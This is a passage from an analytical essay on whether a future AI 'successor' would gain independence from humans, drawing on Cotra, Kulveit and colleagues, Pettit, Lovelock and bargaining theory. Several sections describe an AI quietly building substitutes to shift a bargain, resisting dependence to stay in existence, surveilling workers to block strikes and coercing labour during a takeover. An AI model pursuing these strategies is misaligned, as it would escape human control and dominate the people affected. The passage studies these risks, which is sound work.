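The table assumes that the successor survives the first few months. With no output, it would have no electricity and could not build substitutes. Suppose it needs 20 per cent of its normal output to keep the power on and carry out repairs. On the path above, its own production would reach that level after about seven and a half months, and the total shortfall until then would be only about 23 days of normal output. A successor with that much in store would end up 5 per cent poorer, while one with nothing in store might never recover.

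If all humans suddenly disappeared, the same three years of adjustment would begin. So whether this successor passes Cotra's removal test might depend on about three weeks' supplies.

Larger stocks do more for the side that can adjust. If the successor had stored a full year's output, it could keep running at about 80 per cent of normal until its own production took over, two and a half years later. Humans with a year's output in store could make up their whole loss for 20 months, but would then drop to 40 per cent of normal and stay there. Those 20 months could still be very useful to humans, because they could strike without an immediate shortfall while the successor was losing the most output. It would lose about 1.2 years of output before their stocks ran out.

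Both sides would therefore have reason to stockpile before a dispute, and to worry if they saw the other doing so. Hirschman described the same behaviour among states as part of the "supply effect" of trade, in which countries use trade to build up stocks and shift their business towards reliable partners. In a column on interest.co.nz, the economist Barry Eichengreen sees this effect today in the stockpiling of rare earths and the drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors.

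The arithmetic is too favorable to the successor in one respect, because it assumes that everything humans provide can be stockpiled. The successor could store chips but not electricians' labor, so to prepare for a strike by electricians it would need equipment that rarely broke down, or robots that could do the wiring.

### Delaying self-sufficiency to keep leverage

Yamakawa thinks that while AI still needs people for physical work, people could use that work as leverage to get knowledge that improves their lives. If humanity deliberately slowed the technologies that would make AI self-sufficient, this mutually useful period would last longer.

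He also warns that AI systems trying to stay in existence may resist being kept dependent, and that the delay could harden a conflict that might not otherwise have arisen. In the worked case, the successor would see each year of delay as another year in which a strike could wipe out its output. If it feared that humans might use this leverage to switch it off, it would want to escape its dependence as soon as possible. It would have trouble telling humans who wanted only a fair share from those who meant to destroy it.

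The danger depends on what the AI systems want and how much they can do to get it. A model that didn't care whether it continued would have no motive to resist. One that did care but was still weak might do better to cooperate and wait.

Delay also takes coordination, because firms and countries that held back would lose business to those that didn't. Even a successful delay is useful only if people gain something lasting from it. If the successor promised humans a tenth of its output for ever while a strike could still ruin it, the threat behind that promise would disappear once it could survive a strike. Humans would do better to ask for things that hold their value after they lose that leverage, such as inspection rights that begin at once, or their own food and power supplies. If these cut humans' lasting loss from 60 per cent to 20 per cent, they would improve the bargain however independent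 the successor became.

### Control by machines that need workers

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls it plausible that AIs could hold robust control of the world while still needing humans for key physical tasks. This would resemble the position of human rulers, who have always depended on other people's labour. Kings relied on others to grow their food, and plantation owners relied on the people they enslaved to harvest their crops. Cotra concludes that it would be a mistake to put off safety measures until a self-sufficient AI population obviously exists.

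Workers who are indispensable as a group may each be easy to replace. Suppose each worker who joins a strike against an AI ruler would gain the equivalent of one month's supplies if it succeeded and lose five months' supplies if it failed. Joining is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above five in six. Each worker has to guess how many others will join, and an AI that monitors their conversations can prevent them from finding out.

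Keohane and Nye warned that economic leverage is unlikely to be enough against a serious use of military force. A successor with armed drones might be able to make people work, and Yamakawa names forced labour as one of the ethical dangers of the transitional period. Coercion works best where the overseer can see whether someone has done the job. An overseer can easily check whether a worker has carried a box, but an engineer who knows a machine's unwritten settings can ruin a batch of chips and blame bad luck. The people with the most tacit knowledge would therefore be the hardest to coerce, until the successor had learned enough to detect sabotage.

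Such a ruler could stay in power for a long time, but unlike a self-sufficient ruler, it would have to keep enough workers alive and reasonably healthy. Cotra expects that if a model tried to take over soon, it would take steps towards greater self-sufficiency, and she suggests trying to detect those steps.

### Living at someone else's mercy

A supplier might have the power to ruin a successor and never use it. Whether that successor is independent is much the same question that the philosopher Philip Pettit asked about people in *Republicanism* (1997). He defines freedom as not being dominated, and says one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. Many liberals hold instead that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. Pettit objects that a slave with a kindly master may suffer no interference, yet has to keep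 the master in a good mood. Interference under a law that the people affected control is not arbitrary, so it does not dominate them.

Pettit counts some refusals as interference, such as a pharmacist's refusal, without good reason, to sell an urgently needed medicine. If the town had only one pharmacy, a sick customer would be at the pharmacist's mercy. With ten competing pharmacies, the customer would need the medicine just as badly but could buy it elsewhere. Similarly, a successor that needed a chemical to survive would be at a human firm's mercy if that firm were the only possible supplier, but not if many suppliers competed to sell it.

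This is the best support for the interdependence argument because it explains how one party can need another and still be free. It also explains what the self-sufficient colony lacks. A successor that made all its own chips would still be dominated if its owners could erase it at will.

Pettit describes two remedies. The weaker side can acquire enough power to resist, or both sides can accept an authority that takes away the stronger side's discretion. Salib and Goldstein's courts for humans and AIs would be an example of the second.

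The definition also applies to humans. In the worked case, a generous successor might keep supplying people for centuries, and they would live well. But because it could cut their output by 60 per cent whenever it liked, they would not be free in Pettit's sense.

Feminist philosophers have made a related case about personal autonomy. In *Reconceiving Autonomy* (1989), the legal theorist Jennifer Nedelsky argued that people become able to direct their own lives through relationships with parents, teachers and friends, and that isolation would make them less able to. In *What Tech Futurists Get Wrong About Human Autonomy*, Siddarth and Nabben apply a similar idea to technology and conclude that "meaningful independence only exists through interdependence". They criticise blockchain enthusiasts for promising people freedom from control (blockchains are shared digital ledgers that no single party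 is supposed to control), and AI enthusiasts for promising freedom from need. If AI met all of people's needs, those people would have very little say in how they were governed.

Relational accounts of autonomy make two claims, which have different consequences for a successor. The causal claim is that an agent needs certain relationships to become autonomous. This is plausibly true of a successor, since present AI models learned from human writing, but it concerns only how the successor developed. The constitutive claim is that autonomy partly consists in having the right relationships now. The philosopher Marina Oshana, for instance, argues that someone under another person's power isn't autonomous, however content they are with it.

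Neither claim requires the relationships to be with humans. The members of an AI population could teach, supply and argue with one another. Siddarth and Nabben write about human communities, and their point that isolation is a poor ideal doesn't imply that a society of machines without people would be isolated.

### Institutions that no longer need people

The argument looks much less reassuring when humans become the dispensable ones. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without human participation. People steer these institutions openly by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. They also influence them simply by being needed, which Kulveit and colleagues think is easy to overlook because it has always been the case.

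States have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This gave them reasons to pay for schools and widen the vote, and it limited how badly they could treat people before the state began to fail. Even a dictator has to staff the security forces with humans, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and Kulveit and colleagues treat these "rentier states" as a small preview of what AI could bring. If a state could tax AI profits and use machines for policing, it would lose much of its practical reason to listen to its citizens. This could happen without any AI planning it, because each firm or ministry would replace people in response to its rivals doing so.

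Binder reaches a similar conclusion from his work on industrial growth. He expects a fully automated economy to need no workers to make its weapons and ever fewer soldiers to use them, so a country with few people could be stronger than a populous one. If output doubled every year, a country two years ahead of its rival would produce four times as much. A government that kept relying on its people for their own good might therefore fall behind one that didn't.

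Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer through investments or state payments but control an ever smaller share of decisions and resources. In the more extreme outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs. State payments would keep people fed, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that the government would gain leverage over its citizens, because they would rely on it for everything and it would no longer rely on them for money.

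People could lose their leverage before machines become self-sufficient. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the first part of automation, then collapse before machines can do every task. The few remaining tasks may not employ enough people to keep everyone else's wages up. Perhaps only the last essential workers could stop production, and they might not bargain on behalf of everyone else.

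The record is mixed on whether being needed protects people. Slave economies depended entirely on enslaved workers, yet slaveholders treated them atrociously, because the workers could not withhold their labour without risking their lives. Present-day states support pensioners and severely disabled people who will never work. Norway has remained a democracy while living partly on oil, though it was already one before it found the oil. So being needed helps mainly when people can refuse to work. Institutions can also look after people they don't need if enough of those in charge care about them, or if the law is hard to change.

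That makes decline avoidable in principle, but it is weak protection. Pensioners in a democracy can vote, and they have younger relatives who work, pay taxes and expect to grow old. If nobody's work were needed, people who depended on the state would have no such allies, unless the machines or their owners filled that role.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also assumes that nobody stops the process. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they share the assumption that AI technology keeps advancing without interruption while human influence shrinks. That assumption is open to question while people still build the power stations and run the fabs, because they could interrupt the advance. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that every firm and country has a reason to carry on, and that the money made from AI would help to buy political support for more of it.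 Whether people interrupt it therefore depends on whether they can coordinate, as it does for workers under an AI ruler.

### Lovelock's reason for machines to keep life

James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed that living things help keep the Earth habitable, made a more hopeful argument in *Novacene* (2019). He expected electronic beings to take over from humans as the most intelligent life on Earth, but thought they would still need organic life to keep the planet cool. The Sun is slowly getting hotter, while plants and algae cool the Earth, partly by drawing carbon dioxide out of the air. Electronic life could in theory stand much more heat than we can, but Lovelock thought that a planet with oceans would become highly corrosive above about 50°C. He believed this gave the machines a strong reason to preserve organic life and live peacefully with us.

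Even if he is right about the chemistry, the life that cools the planet is mostly in forests, soils and the sea, and it did so for billions of years before there were people. Humans are now warming the planet. A successor that valued the biosphere as a cooling system would have a reason to protect plankton and, if anything, to want fewer humans burning coal.

It might not need the plankton for ever either. The Sun brightens by about 1 per cent in 100 million years, which leaves plenty of time to develop other ways to cool the planet, such as shading it from space. Machines might also move somewhere colder. Lovelock's argument is stronger for a young successor, which would inherit a working climate and have no quick way to replace it.

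Even then, needing algae would differ from needing engineers, who can threaten to stop work or ask for something in return. The successor would be vulnerable to a collapse of the biosphere, as farmers are to drought, but it wouldn't be subject to anyone's will. The dependence would give humans leverage only if they could credibly threaten to wreck the biosphere, which would kill them before it killed the successor.

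### Self-sufficiency as an outside option

The best reply in defense of self-sufficiency is that it helps set the terms of a bargain. A party's outside option is what it would have if it stopped dealing with the other party, and this can change the bargain even if no one ever uses it.

In the worked case, the two sides together produce 200 units a year. Suppose they agree to split the gains from cooperating equally. If the successor has prepared nothing, a break would at first leave it with 0 and the humans with 40, so cooperation adds 160. Each side gets 80 of that, so the successor ends up with 80 and the humans with 120. Now suppose the successor has quietly spent three years building substitutes. A break would leave it with 95 and the humans still with 40, so cooperation adds only 65, and the split becomes 127.5 for the successor and 72.5 for the humans. Trade goes on as before and people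 do the same jobs, but 47.5 units a year have moved from the humans to the successor.

The reply is too strong if it means that the outside option shapes every bargain. In a 1986 paper on bargaining models, the economists Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky distinguished what a party gets during a dispute from what it gets by leaving for good. Suppose an even split would give each side 100, and the successor could get 95 on its own. If the two sides keep trading during the dispute, the successor can't gain by threatening to leave, because humans could ignore the threat. If trade stops until they agree, the successor lives on 95 while the humans live on 40, so it can hold out longer. Humans would therefore want contracts that kept supplies flowing during a dispute.

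For some purposes the two views don't compete. Imagine a successor that makes everything it needs except one essential chemical, which it buys from 20 competing human firms and keeps in a ten-year supply. No firm could dictate terms to it, so in the bargaining sense it is about as independent as Japan. But if a plague killed every human, it would have to learn to make the chemical within ten years or shut down. Its need for the chemical matters for whether civilisation could continue without people, while the competition among its suppliers matters for who will get their way next year.

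The views conflict over what would make either side secure. On the interdependence view, good terms are enough, so a successor would be secure with its 20 suppliers and humans would be secure under fair laws, whether or not either could manage alone. A defender of self-sufficiency would answer that terms can change. Twenty competing suppliers can form a cartel, as oil exporters did, and a parliament of machines could repeal a law that protects people.

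This objection isn't decisive for the successor. A ten-year stock would give it time to respond to a cartel, and making its own supply of the chemical might be a poor use of resources if the suppliers were reliable. The objection is stronger for humans, because people who had lost their productive role would have nothing comparable to fall back on when the law changed. They would be safer with farms and power stations they could run without the machines, even if they never had to.
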